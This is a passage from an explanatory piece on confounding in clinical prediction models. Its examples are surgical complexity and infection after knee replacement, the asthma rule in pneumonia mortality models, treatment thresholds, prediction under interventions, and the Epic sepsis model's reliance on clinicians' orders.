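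Other results from Namba and colleagues fit the proxy reading. The hazard of infection was 4.76 times as high when the surgeon had to release the thigh muscle to reach the joint, which is usually a sign of a stiff or scarred knee. It was 3.23 times as high in patients whose arthritis came from an old injury, and 1.53 times as high when the surgeon used cement containing antibiotics. The antibiotics are unlikely to cause infections, and surgeons probably chose this cement for patients they were already worried about.

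Shin, Kim and Han (2024), in *Greater Risk of Periprosthetic Joint Infection Associated with Prolonged Operative Time*, combined 17 studies with 427,361 patients. The odds of infection were 1.50 times as high for operations over 90 minutes as for shorter ones, and 1.56 times as high with a 120-minute cut-off. Shin and colleagues conclude that surgeons should try to reduce operating time, but concede that they did not fully control for problems that both lengthen surgery and raise the risk of infection.

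The added risk is concentrated in the longest operations. In *Surgical Duration Implicated in Major Postoperative Complications*, which covers 189,297 knee replacements, operations of 71 to 86 minutes had no more complications than shorter ones, while those of 87 minutes or more had more infections. *Risk factors associated with surgical site infections following joint replacement surgery* cites a series of 17,342 hip and knee replacements in which joint infection followed 0.7% of operations under an hour, 0.7% of those between 60 and 90 minutes, and 1.4% of longer ones. If each minute of exposure added the same risk, the rate should also have risen between the first two groups. A rise only in the last group would be more expected if difficult cases made up much of that group, although there could also be a threshold effect, for instance if the antibiotic given before surgery wears off.

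Results also vary between studies. *Infections of Tumor Prostheses*, a review, cites an estimate of 13% more surgical-site infections for each additional 15 minutes of operating time across many types of surgery. It also cites a study of 9,245 hip and knee patients that found no independent link between operating time and infection, and others in which longer operations had fewer infections.

The most informative large study, Badawy, Espehaug and colleagues' *Patient and surgical factors affecting procedure duration and revision risk* (2017), analysed 28,262 knee replacements in Norway, 311 of which needed a revision for deep infection. The hazard of such a revision was 1.8 times as high for operations of 110 minutes or more as for those under 75 minutes. Adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, general health and complications during surgery reduced the ratio to 1.5. The ratio was 1.1 (0.7 to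 1.7) among 16,257 low-risk patients, who had ordinary arthritis, reasonable health, no earlier fracture or bone surgery at the knee and no complications during the operation.

The ratio shrank as the patients became more alike, as it would if operating time were a proxy. But the interval for low-risk patients includes 1.5, so operating time could still have a real effect in that group. Badawy and colleagues also excluded constrained and stemmed implants, which removed many of the knees that would score highest on the complexity index.

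In the same data, surgeons used computer navigation to position the implant, which takes extra time, in 18% of the longest operations and 2.5% of the shortest. Yet navigated operations had the same infection hazard as the others (hazard ratio 1.0, interval 0.7 to 1.5). Navigation lengthens surgery for reasons unrelated to the state of the knee, much as a weekend shortens a hospital stay for reasons unrelated to the patient's recovery. The parallel is imperfect because surgeons choose when to navigate, but the result is evidence against a large effect of operating time alone on infection.

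The larger studies are compatible with the New Zealand one. A 9% increase in risk per 15 minutes is about 0.6% per minute, well inside the interval that Hoskins and colleagues report. In their data, each marker of complexity added about nine minutes of surgery. Even if the whole 9% were causal, nine minutes would raise the risk of infection by only about 5%, or roughly a ninth of the association between a marker and infection on the logarithmic scale. The study had too few infections to measure the effect of time well, but these figures still support the conclusion that operating time does not account for most of the link between complexity and infection.

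A small matched study by Costa and colleagues, which Hoskins and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. It compared 74 knees with constrained implants and 74 with a less restrictive design. Six knees in the first group became infected and none in the second, although average operating times differed by only seven minutes.

### Negative controls

A negative control repeats an analysis with an outcome that the exposure should not affect, or with an exposure that should not affect the outcome. If an association still appears, bias is probably the cause.

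The control outcome for the complexity index was aseptic revision. If patients with complex knees were generally sicker, or if surgeons were quicker to reoperate on them, both septic and aseptic revision should have been more common in these patients, but only septic revision clearly was. Treating the two hazard ratios as independent, the ratio between them is roughly 1.5 (95% interval about 1.1 to 2.1), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

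The control is imperfect, however. The exposure should not be able to influence a control outcome, but surgeons fit stems partly to stop implants from coming loose. If complex knees are prone to loosening and stems prevent it, the two effects could cancel out and give a ratio near 1. In the raw counts, aseptic revisions were somewhat more common among knees with two or more markers (5.6%) than among those with none (3.6%), although ten revisions are too few to establish a difference. The control also detects only biases that affect both outcomes. Diabetes or badly scarred skin could raise the risk of infection without loosening an implant, and the analysis adjusted for neither.

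Hoskins and colleagues added leg alignment as a control exposure. They had X-rays from before and after surgery for 1,594 knees and classed alignment as neutral if the hip, knee and ankle were within three degrees of a straight line.

| Exposure | Hazard ratio for infection | Hazard ratio for aseptic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Each complexity marker | 1.61 (1.27–2.04) | 1.06 (0.84–1.33) |
| Neutral alignment | 0.87 (0.41–1.87) | 0.42 (0.26–0.67) |
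| Each degree away from neutral | 1.08 (0.94–1.23) | 1.22 (1.12–1.33) |
| Each minute of operating time, with complexity held constant | 1.002 (0.990–1.015) | 1.009 (1.001–1.017) |

Neutral alignment was associated with less than half the hazard of aseptic revision, which is plausible because a straight leg loads the implant evenly. It had no clear link with infection. The researchers argue that if healthier patients or better follow-up had produced the first result, infections should have fallen too. They regard this control as the core of the study's method.

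The infection estimate comes from only 27 infections, and its interval runs from 0.41 to 1.87, so it does not exclude an effect as large as the one on aseptic revision. The difference between the two alignment estimates could easily be due to chance. The control mainly tests the link between alignment and loosening. For complexity, it provides only indirect evidence that no general bias affects every kind of revision in these data.

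In the last row of the table, an extra half hour of surgery was associated with a 31% higher hazard of aseptic revision, even with complexity held constant. Operating time in this hospital was probably a proxy for something the five markers do not capture, such as technical trouble or a less experienced surgeon. Bacteria entering an open wound would not explain the association unless some of those revisions were for undiagnosed infections.

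### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Negative controls look for signs of bias. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, instead measures how much bias it would take to explain a result away. Suppose a hidden factor is *a* times as common among exposed patients as among unexposed ones and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*. Even if the exposure does nothing, the factor can produce an apparent risk ratio of up to

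a × b / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength at which this bound equals the observed risk ratio, RR, when *a* and *b* are the same. Replacing both with E and solving the equation gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Infection is rare here, so the hazard ratio approximates the risk ratio. The E-value is 1.61 + √(1.61 × 0.61) = 2.60 for the estimate of 1.61 and 1.27 + √(1.27 × 0.27) = 1.86 for the lower confidence limit of 1.27.

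To account for the whole estimate, a hidden factor linked equally strongly to the index and to infection would need both links to be at least 2.60, beyond what age, sex, body mass index and general health already explain. Two links of 1.86 could be enough to make the confidence interval include 1. If the links were unequal, a factor that doubled the risk of infection would have to be about four times as common with each additional marker to account for the whole estimate.

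Whether 2.60 is large depends on which risk factors could plausibly be missing from the analysis. Diabetes had a hazard ratio of only 1.28 in the American series, so it could not explain the result alone. Arthritis from an old injury had a ratio of 3.23, and it must be far more common among complex knees, because an old fracture is one of the markers of complexity. Hoskins and colleagues wanted to know whether the operation carries a risk independent of the patient, but two of their five markers, the old implant and the deformity or fracture, describe the knee before surgery. The index therefore combines a difficult operation with a damaged joint. No E-value can resolve this problem, and the data are too sparse to separate the two effects. When the researchers tried to estimate the effect of each marker, the model failed because some rare combinations of markers contained only infected knees.

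The E-value also depends on how the analyst expresses the result. For the same knees, comparing the five-year infection rates of 5.9% and 1.5% gives a ratio of 3.9 and an E-value of 7.3. This comparison is unadjusted and based on ten infections, although its E-value makes the result look much more robust than 2.60 does.

### Foreign material and the bacterial dose

A statistical link is easier to accept as causal if there is a known mechanism. Hoskins and colleagues cite animal experiments by Zimmerli and colleagues in which a foreign body reduced the dose of *Staphylococcus aureus* needed to start an infection by orders of magnitude. White blood cells at an implant's surface also killed bacteria poorly. A constrained implant with stems has a larger surface than a standard one, so it might give bacteria more places to settle.

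Old metalwork could also contribute to infection because some patients may already carry bacteria in the knee when the replacement begins. In a study by Fuchs and colleagues, bacteria grew from 27% of plates, screws and similar implants from patients without symptoms, and growth was seven times as common at the knee as at the hip.

These findings make it credible that complexity affects infection risk, but they do not measure the effect. Every patient in the study received a large foreign body, whereas the animal experiments tested a foreign body against none, without comparing implants of different sizes. If extra implant surface greatly increased the risk, we might expect more infections among knees with a single marker. The study found no notable excess in that group, although the interval (0.6% to 3.5%) is wide enough to allow for a doubling of the infection rate.

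A confirmed specific prediction is better evidence than a general mechanism. If old metal harbours bacteria, infection should be more likely in knees that still contain metal than in knees from which it has been removed. Suzuki and colleagues found this pattern in 2,022 knees, where retained material was a stronger risk factor than earlier fracture surgery itself.

Longer operations could plausibly cause infection themselves, so plausibility alone is not enough to tell whether the risk comes from operating time or surgical complexity. Shin and colleagues list longer exposure to bacteria in the air, drying of the tissue, lack of oxygen under the tourniquet and falling antibiotic levels as possible mechanisms. These are as plausible as the growth of bacteria along a urinary catheter, but researchers have measured how risk rises with each day of catheter use far more directly than how it rises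 with operating time.

Oya, Matsumura and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of Intraoperative Bacterial Contamination in Surgical Instruments*, tested part of the exposure theory during 78 hip replacements in Japan. They swabbed the tool that shapes the thigh bone at the end of each operation and found bacteria in three cases, all among the 55 operations that took less than 90 minutes. The team had expected the opposite, but this result would occur by chance about a third of the time if duration made no difference. None of these patients developed a joint infection, so the study provides little evidence about whether duration affects infection itself.

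### What a surgeon can use before the operation

Even if operating time and complexity predicted infection equally well, complexity would be more useful for planning. The surgeon can count the markers of complexity from the X-ray and the surgical plan, then use them to discuss the risk with the patient, choose preventive treatment and schedule the operation. The actual operating time is known only after the operation. The surgeon could estimate it beforehand, but would base the estimate largely on the same features of the knee.

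The complexity index predicts infection only modestly. A model combining it with age, sex, body mass index and general health had a concordance (a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time) of 0.68, measured in the same patients used to fit the model. A calculator by Tan and colleagues, which uses 17 variables and deliberately excludes operating time, had an AUC of 0.83, but Pourghazi and colleagues list a later test in 2,684 other patients in which its AUC was only 0.72. The most influential of the 42 factors Tan and colleagues examined was an earlier open operation on the joint, which overlaps with the complexity index.

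Hoskins and colleagues present the index as unfinished. All their patients came from one institution, where a few surgeons' habits could affect both the choice of implant and the infection rate. There were 51 infections, so moving a few cases from one group to another would noticeably change the results. They propose testing the index next in another group of patients with recorded operating times. That study should also record who operated, because comparing complex and simple knees treated by the same surgeon would remove differences in skill and speed between surgeons.

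They suggest stronger preventive treatment for knees with two or more markers. These knees made up 6% of the total and had 20% of the infections, so preventing every infection among them would still leave 41 of the 51. The study also tested no preventive treatment. An effective treatment would be more worthwhile in higher-risk knees, but only a trial in complex knees could show whether, for example, a longer course of antibiotics prevents infections.

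The case for simply operating faster is weaker. If the 9% increase per 15 minutes in the American series were entirely causal, shortening every operation by 15 minutes would prevent about 6 infections per 10,000 knees. Surgeons could save some of that time safely by having the right instruments ready. But a surgeon could also save 15 minutes by leaving out a stem that the knee needed, which would improve the recorded time but raise the patient's risk of a loose implant.

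## Asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia

In most of the cases so far, a variable looked more harmful than it was. Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look harmless, because patients who get early and intensive care may do better than patients who started at lower risk.

The best-known example comes from the Cost-Effective Health Care project, which researchers in Pittsburgh ran in the 1990s. They wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which costs less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable. A doctor who was unsure whether to admit a patient could consult a model that predicted the patient's risk of death.

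### Rules from patients who were all in hospital

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, such as age, chronic illnesses, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All eight had similar error rates. When a model classified about 30% of patients as likely survivors, fewer than 1.5% of them died.

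One of the methods learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used one program to generate a large set of rules and a second to select the subset with the lowest total cost of errors. Labelling a patient who died as low-risk had a higher cost than labelling a survivor as high-risk. With a cost ratio of 30 to 1, the selected rules labelled 1,521 test patients as low-risk, of whom 15 (1.0%) died. This matched the 1% death rate that the project's clinicians considered acceptable.

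But "low risk" here meant a low risk of dying in hospital. The database contained only inpatients, so Ambrosino and colleagues had to assume that patients who did well in hospital would do equally well at home. They acknowledged this assumption and planned to check the chosen model on a second dataset that included outpatients.

For each measurement, the database held the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor in the emergency department has to decide before most of those hours have passed, so the models' accuracy may partly reflect information that would have come too late.

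The same 14,199 records were the basis of the Pneumonia Severity Index, which sorts patients into five risk classes. According to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, American guidelines prefer this index for deciding whom to admit, and the index recommends home treatment for the two lowest classes.

### The asthma rule and its explanation

Ambrosino and colleagues printed two of their rules as examples, neither about asthma. The asthma rule became famous through a later paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, a member of the project, with Lou and colleagues. They report that the rule learner produced "has asthma, therefore lower risk", and that logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia.

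The project's neural network was its most accurate model by AUC, but the team decided not to use it on patients. The network had presumably learned the same pattern about asthma, which the team could have corrected. They were more worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues attribute the rule to treatment. They state that patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, where care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes more cautiously how the team arrived at this explanation. When the team asked doctors about the rule at a project meeting, the doctors replied that these patients were probably admitted at once, or possibly even sent to intensive care. Caruana adds that people with asthma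 may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

The explanation was an expert judgement that the project's data could not test, because none of the 46 variables records intensive care or any other treatment. Hospital admission cannot explain the difference, because every patient in the data was admitted.

Selection is a rival explanation. If doctors admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild, the asthma patients in a hospital database will be less ill on average than the others. This would be the same collider bias that gave age the wrong sign in the simulation by Carriero and colleagues. Adjusting for recorded severity would remove only part of the bias.

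Later studies of other patients give this explanation some support. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014) followed 4,079 people with pneumonia, 139 of whom had asthma. Those with asthma were nine years younger on average and had less severe pneumonia on admission. Their mortality was similar to that of the other patients, although 139 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

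In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, all 2,469 patients had severe sepsis and were in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Access to intensive care cannot explain that gap, since every patient had it. But these figures are unadjusted and come from patients with sepsis, and those with asthma may have been admitted to intensive care earlier in their illness.

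A direct test would need records of when each patient arrived, how ill they were and where they were treated. Periods when intensive care is full would be especially useful. If intensive care protects patients with asthma, their advantage should shrink during these periods.

The practical danger is the same under either explanation, because the low death rate applies to patients whom doctors had admitted and does not show that a patient with asthma would be safe at home.

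### One curve per variable

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each variable:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the predicted risk of death and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each f is a curve that shows how many points a variable adds or subtracts at each of its values. In logistic regression, the curve for a numerical variable has to be a straight line, but an additive model can fit any shape. A reader can inspect each curve on its own.

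The curve for age, for example, is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The difference between a 40-year-old and an 86-year-old is 0.62 points, which multiplies the odds of death by e^0.62, or about 1.9. The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, and displayed each as a heat map.

Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. The full model had an AUC of 0.857 in the test patients, compared with 0.854 without the pairs, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but they show that a readable model can be at least as accurate as an opaque one.

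The curve for asthma has only two points, one for "no" and a lower one for "yes". In a later additive model of the same data, asthma lowered the predicted odds of death by about 20%. A patient with a 10% risk based on all other factors would have a predicted risk of about 8% if they had asthma.

An expert can easily edit the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The fitting procedure centres every curve on an average of zero, so deleting the term hardly changes the average prediction across all patients.

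The new model also linked a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease to a lower risk of death. In the later analysis, the odds of death were lower by more than 30% for chest pain and 18% for chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma, since people with these conditions may get earlier and more intensive care. They proposed removing or editing both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

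The chest-pain term may have another explanation. The only chest-pain variable that Cooper and colleagues list is *pleuritic* pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause. If this is the same variable, it describes a symptom of the current illness and does not necessarily mean that the patient was already under a doctor's care. Removing the term would then discard information about the type or stage of the pneumonia.

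### The limits of editing

Someone has to notice a suspicious term before anyone can edit it. The rule learner produced no rule about chest pain, and the project's researchers did not recognise the chest pain pattern until they saw it in the additive model some twenty years later. An expert can read the pneumonia model's 56 terms one by one, but a model for readmission in the same paper has more than 4,000. It is uncertain whether clinicians would spot the suspicious terms even in a short list.

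The problem with asthma was easy to notice because its term had the wrong sign. Suppose that a condition doubles the odds of death without treatment. If treatment cuts the odds by 60%, the model will show a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which makes the condition look protective, and a doctor may well object. If treatment cuts them by only 40%, the factor will be 1.2. The condition then looks like a mild risk factor, which seems reasonable, but 1.2 is still far below the factor of 2 for untreated patients.

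Editing the model also doesn't reveal the risk for a patient with asthma who is treated at home. Deleting the asthma term raises the prediction in the earlier example from 8% to 10%, but 10% is the risk for a similar patient without asthma who is treated in hospital. The risk for the patient with asthma at home could be far higher, and these data cannot show by how much. An expert who redraws the term has to supply the value from other studies or from judgement.

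If developers remove the asthma column and refit the model, wheezing and chronic lung disease may take over part of its effect. The number of chronic conditions may do the same, because asthma is one of the ten illnesses counted. Caruana therefore advises developers to keep variables like asthma during training and edit the finished model. This is better than deleting the column because the asthma term absorbs much of the misleading signal when the column is kept, but correlated terms may still hold some of it.

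Whether to edit the asthma term depends on how the model is used. As Caruana points out, an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should leave it in, because patients with asthma did die less often. But the same prediction is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

### Jumps and reversals at treatment thresholds

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) partly automate the search for suspicious terms. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. If the treatment works, the risk of death may drop suddenly at that number, or it may rise and then fall as the measurement gets worse.

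To see how both shapes arise, suppose that a patient's risk without treatment rises with the level of some substance in the blood, and that treatment brings every patient's risk to 15%.

| Level | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Observed if doctors treat everyone from level 4 | Observed if they treat half at level 4 and all at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
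| 4 | 30% | 15% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Under the strict rule, the observed risk drops abruptly at level 4. Under the loose rule, it rises and then falls. Under both rules, patients at level 3 would benefit from treatment but do not get it because the threshold is too high. A model trained on the observed risks would rank patients at level 5 as safer than those at level 3, even though the untreated risk at level 5 is twice as high.

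Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight such cases by combining four kinds of treatment benefit, such as a constant benefit or a cap on the risk, with strict or loose adherence to a treatment threshold. All the distortions they found in the resulting risk curves were jumps or reversals. Treatment thresholds can therefore produce these shapes, but other causes could too.

To find the shapes in real data, the researchers fit an additive model and apply two tests to its curves. The test for a jump replaces the curve around a possible threshold with a straight line between the neighbouring points, and then compares how well the two versions fit the outcomes:

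T = log-likelihood with the jump − log-likelihood with the straight line

A large positive T is evidence of a real jump. The test for a reversal checks whether the slope of the curve changes sign. It counts only peaks, because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a measurement. In both tests, the researchers refit the model to resampled data to see how uncertain the result is.

Lengerich and colleagues' main example is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Two common severity scores for intensive care use 3.5 mg/dL as a threshold and count higher values as worse. In data on 76,540 stays at a Boston hospital, the risk of death was highest at about 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. The researchers infer that dialysis protects the patients with the highest values,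 and suggest that wider use might help patients with lower values.

The match between the risk curve and the treatment curve makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it. People on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine even when they are stable, whereas a moderate value may mean that the kidneys have just begun to fail in a patient in shock. In that case, the peak would reflect two different groups of patients, and earlier dialysis might not help those in shock. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies can establish a causal link, and they warn that sparse data can produce false jumps.

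Blood sodium shows a similar pattern. In three generations of data from the same hospital, mortality fell once sodium exceeded 150 mEq/L, the level at which doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145, the upper end of the healthy range. Other distortions faded over the decades. For example, a steep rise in risk with blood urea had largely disappeared in the newest data, probably because treatment had improved.

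Neither test could have found the asthma rule, because asthma is a yes-or-no variable. Its curve has only two points, so it cannot have a peak or a gradual slope to compare a jump with. For such variables, someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether the sign and size of the effect make sense.

### Predicting the risk under a stated treatment

To decide whether to admit a patient, a doctor needs the patient's risk of death both at home and in hospital, and an ordinary model provides neither. Van Geloven and colleagues examine three common ways developers handle treatment that some patients in the data have already had, and all three can give the wrong answer.

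Consider an invented group of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, of whom 600 are mildly ill and 400 severely ill. Doctors treat 300 of the mild patients at home, of whom 6 die (2%), and the other 300 in hospital, of whom 3 die (1%). They treat 20 of the severe patients at home, of whom 4 die (20%), and the other 380 in hospital, of whom 19 die (5%). The developers have no record of severity.

| Approach | Estimated risk of death |
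|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Use only patients treated at home | 10 of 320 (3.1%) |
| Include place of treatment as a predictor | 3.1% at home, 3.2% in hospital |
| Correct comparison for the whole group | 9.2% at home, 2.6% in hospital |

Sending everyone home would nearly triple the number of deaths, from 32 to 92, even though the first three estimates suggest that home is as safe as hospital. The correct figures come from calculating the risk separately for mild and severe patients and weighting each risk by that group's share of patients. For treatment at home, this is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%.

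A model that ignores treatment predicts risk under current care, which is the fault in the asthma case. Van Geloven and colleagues find the same problem in QRISK3, a British model that estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk and helps doctors decide whom to offer statins. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during those ten years. A person may therefore have a low predicted risk because similar people later took statins.

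Restricting the data to one treatment group fails because doctors chose who was in it. A review of models for patients on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body found 58 studies, all limited to treated patients. Eleven aimed to inform the decision to start treatment, but their predictions may not hold for patients whom doctors would not previously have put on the machine.

Including treatment as a predictor leaves the estimates open to confounding, as with the blood-pressure tablets in the New Zealand model. Including a mediator can also make the estimates misleading. In a British study of 17 million adults, smokers appeared to have a lower risk of death from COVID-19 than non-smokers, probably in part because the model adjusted for lung disease, which smoking causes. According to van Geloven and colleagues, French policymakers nearly excluded smokers from protective measures as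 a result.

Selection can also make a risk factor look protective. Among people with heart disease, those with obesity often have lower mortality. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so patients without obesity are more likely to have another cause, which may be more dangerous and which gaining weight would not remove.

The alternative is called prediction under interventions. Developers first specify the patients, the treatment options, the moment of decision, the outcome and the period it covers. They then estimate each patient's risk under each option, using a randomised trial or methods that adjust for the reasons behind past treatment choices. The variables needed for that adjustment can differ from those the doctor later enters into the model.

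This requires data that hospitals often lack. In the invented example, the calculation works only if the data include severity and some severe patients who stayed at home. The 14,199 records included nobody treated at home, so no statistical method could have estimated the risk at home from them alone.

### When accuracy survives and patients do worse

Once doctors act on a model, they change the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way without becoming less accurate.

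They describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

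Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Withdrawing radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours causes 20 more deaths and raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

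A change in AUC therefore doesn't show whether a model helped or harmed patients. If a hospital used to admit everyone with pneumonia and began sending "low-risk" patients with asthma home, more of them would die, their death rate would move closer to that of the high-risk group, and the AUC would fall. The AUC would also fall if a model prompted doctors to give high-risk patients an effective treatment they had not been getting. To tell harm from benefit, an analyst has to know how doctors treated patients before they used the model.

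Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, also can't show whether using a model helps or harms patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% of them survive, so a calibration check would reveal a change. But a beneficial model would also lose its calibration, because using it would prevent some of the predicted deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if the decisions based on it don't change outcomes.

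These proofs assume a single yes-or-no predictor and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more varied, so the results cannot show how often harmful models go undetected. In numerical experiments, however, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose without extreme treatment effects.

They recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. Cooper and colleagues had also called for randomised trials, as the preferred way to validate predictions about who can stay at home. A trial of a pneumonia model would have to follow the patients sent home as closely as those in hospital, and include enough people with asthma to see whether they die more often.

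## Sepsis alerts that depend on clinicians' orders

In the pneumonia data, treatment changed the outcome. Clinicians' decisions can also enter a model as inputs. Suppose a doctor who suspects that a patient has sepsis orders a blood culture to look for bacteria and a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), and starts antibiotics. The orders appear in the electronic record straight away. A model that uses them then raises the patient's risk score, and the doctor gets an alert about an illness they are already investigating.

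Such a model can look accurate. In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 40 of them before the diagnosis is clear, and for 95 of the other 950 patients. A model that uses only culture orders has an AUC of 0.85, and 30% of its alerts are correct. But it produces no alert for the ten septic patients whom the doctors overlooked, for whom an alert would have been most useful.

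In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from information leakage, because the order was already in the record when the model ran. Their framework requires developers to find out why staff entered the order and to test how well the model works in the period before anyone suspects the illness.

Clinicians' judgment can also enter a model through the outcome it is trained to predict. If a hospital dates the onset of sepsis by the first dose of antibiotics, a model trained on that date predicts when doctors will start antibiotics, even if orders are removed from its inputs.

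### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression whose inputs include antibiotics. It recalculates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, this range is a 95% confidence interval from three sites, and Epic gave no single estimate. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The meta-analysis later pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, but results varied greatly between hospitals.

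Different definitions of sepsis explain part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of American health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

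At the alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of the Michigan hospitalisations, and 12% of those involved sepsis. It caught 843 of the 2,552 septic patients. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so nearly four out of five correct alerts were for patients whom the staff had treated promptly.

### Scores from before the first order

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They counted antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff were planning treatment. In 84.8% of the septic hospitalisations, the first such sign came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. An analysis that uses only scores from before the criteria were met therefore still includes many from after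 staff had begun to act.

*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports supporting evidence from a survey of 153 clinicians. When shown descriptions of real cases, the clinicians said they would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria for Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues gave each hospitalisation its highest score within the period they were examining, and repeated the analysis for three periods.

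| Scores included | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With only the earliest scores, the model was no better than guessing. The AUC was also lower for scores from before the blood culture (0.53) than for scores from before fluids (0.61). Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this difference is consistent with a model that relies on their suspicion. Kamran and colleagues conclude that the model does not help to identify sepsis before clinicians recognise it.

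Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Outcomes could improve even if the AUC of 0.47 is correct, because an alert that comes after the first culture could still remind a busy team to give the antibiotics. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

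### Why the fall does not measure clinicians' judgment

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 as the part of the model's accuracy that came from doctors, because removing the later scores also changes which patients and moments the analysis covers and how far ahead the model has to predict.

The AUC can fall just as far for a model that uses no orders. Suppose an alert depends only on body temperature. Of the patients who develop sepsis, 70% reach the alert temperature before they meet the criteria, but only 40% reach it before the first order, because their fever is still rising. Among patients without sepsis, 20% reach it at some point. The AUC drops from 0.75 to 0.60, the same 0.15 fall as for the Epic model.

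Kamran and colleagues had a comparison of this kind, a simple model designed to avoid clinicians' orders and built from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, more than half as much as the Epic model's. The remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's fall is better evidence that it depended on orders, but does not measure that dependence either, because the two models differed in other ways and nurses may record vital signs more often when a patient worries them.

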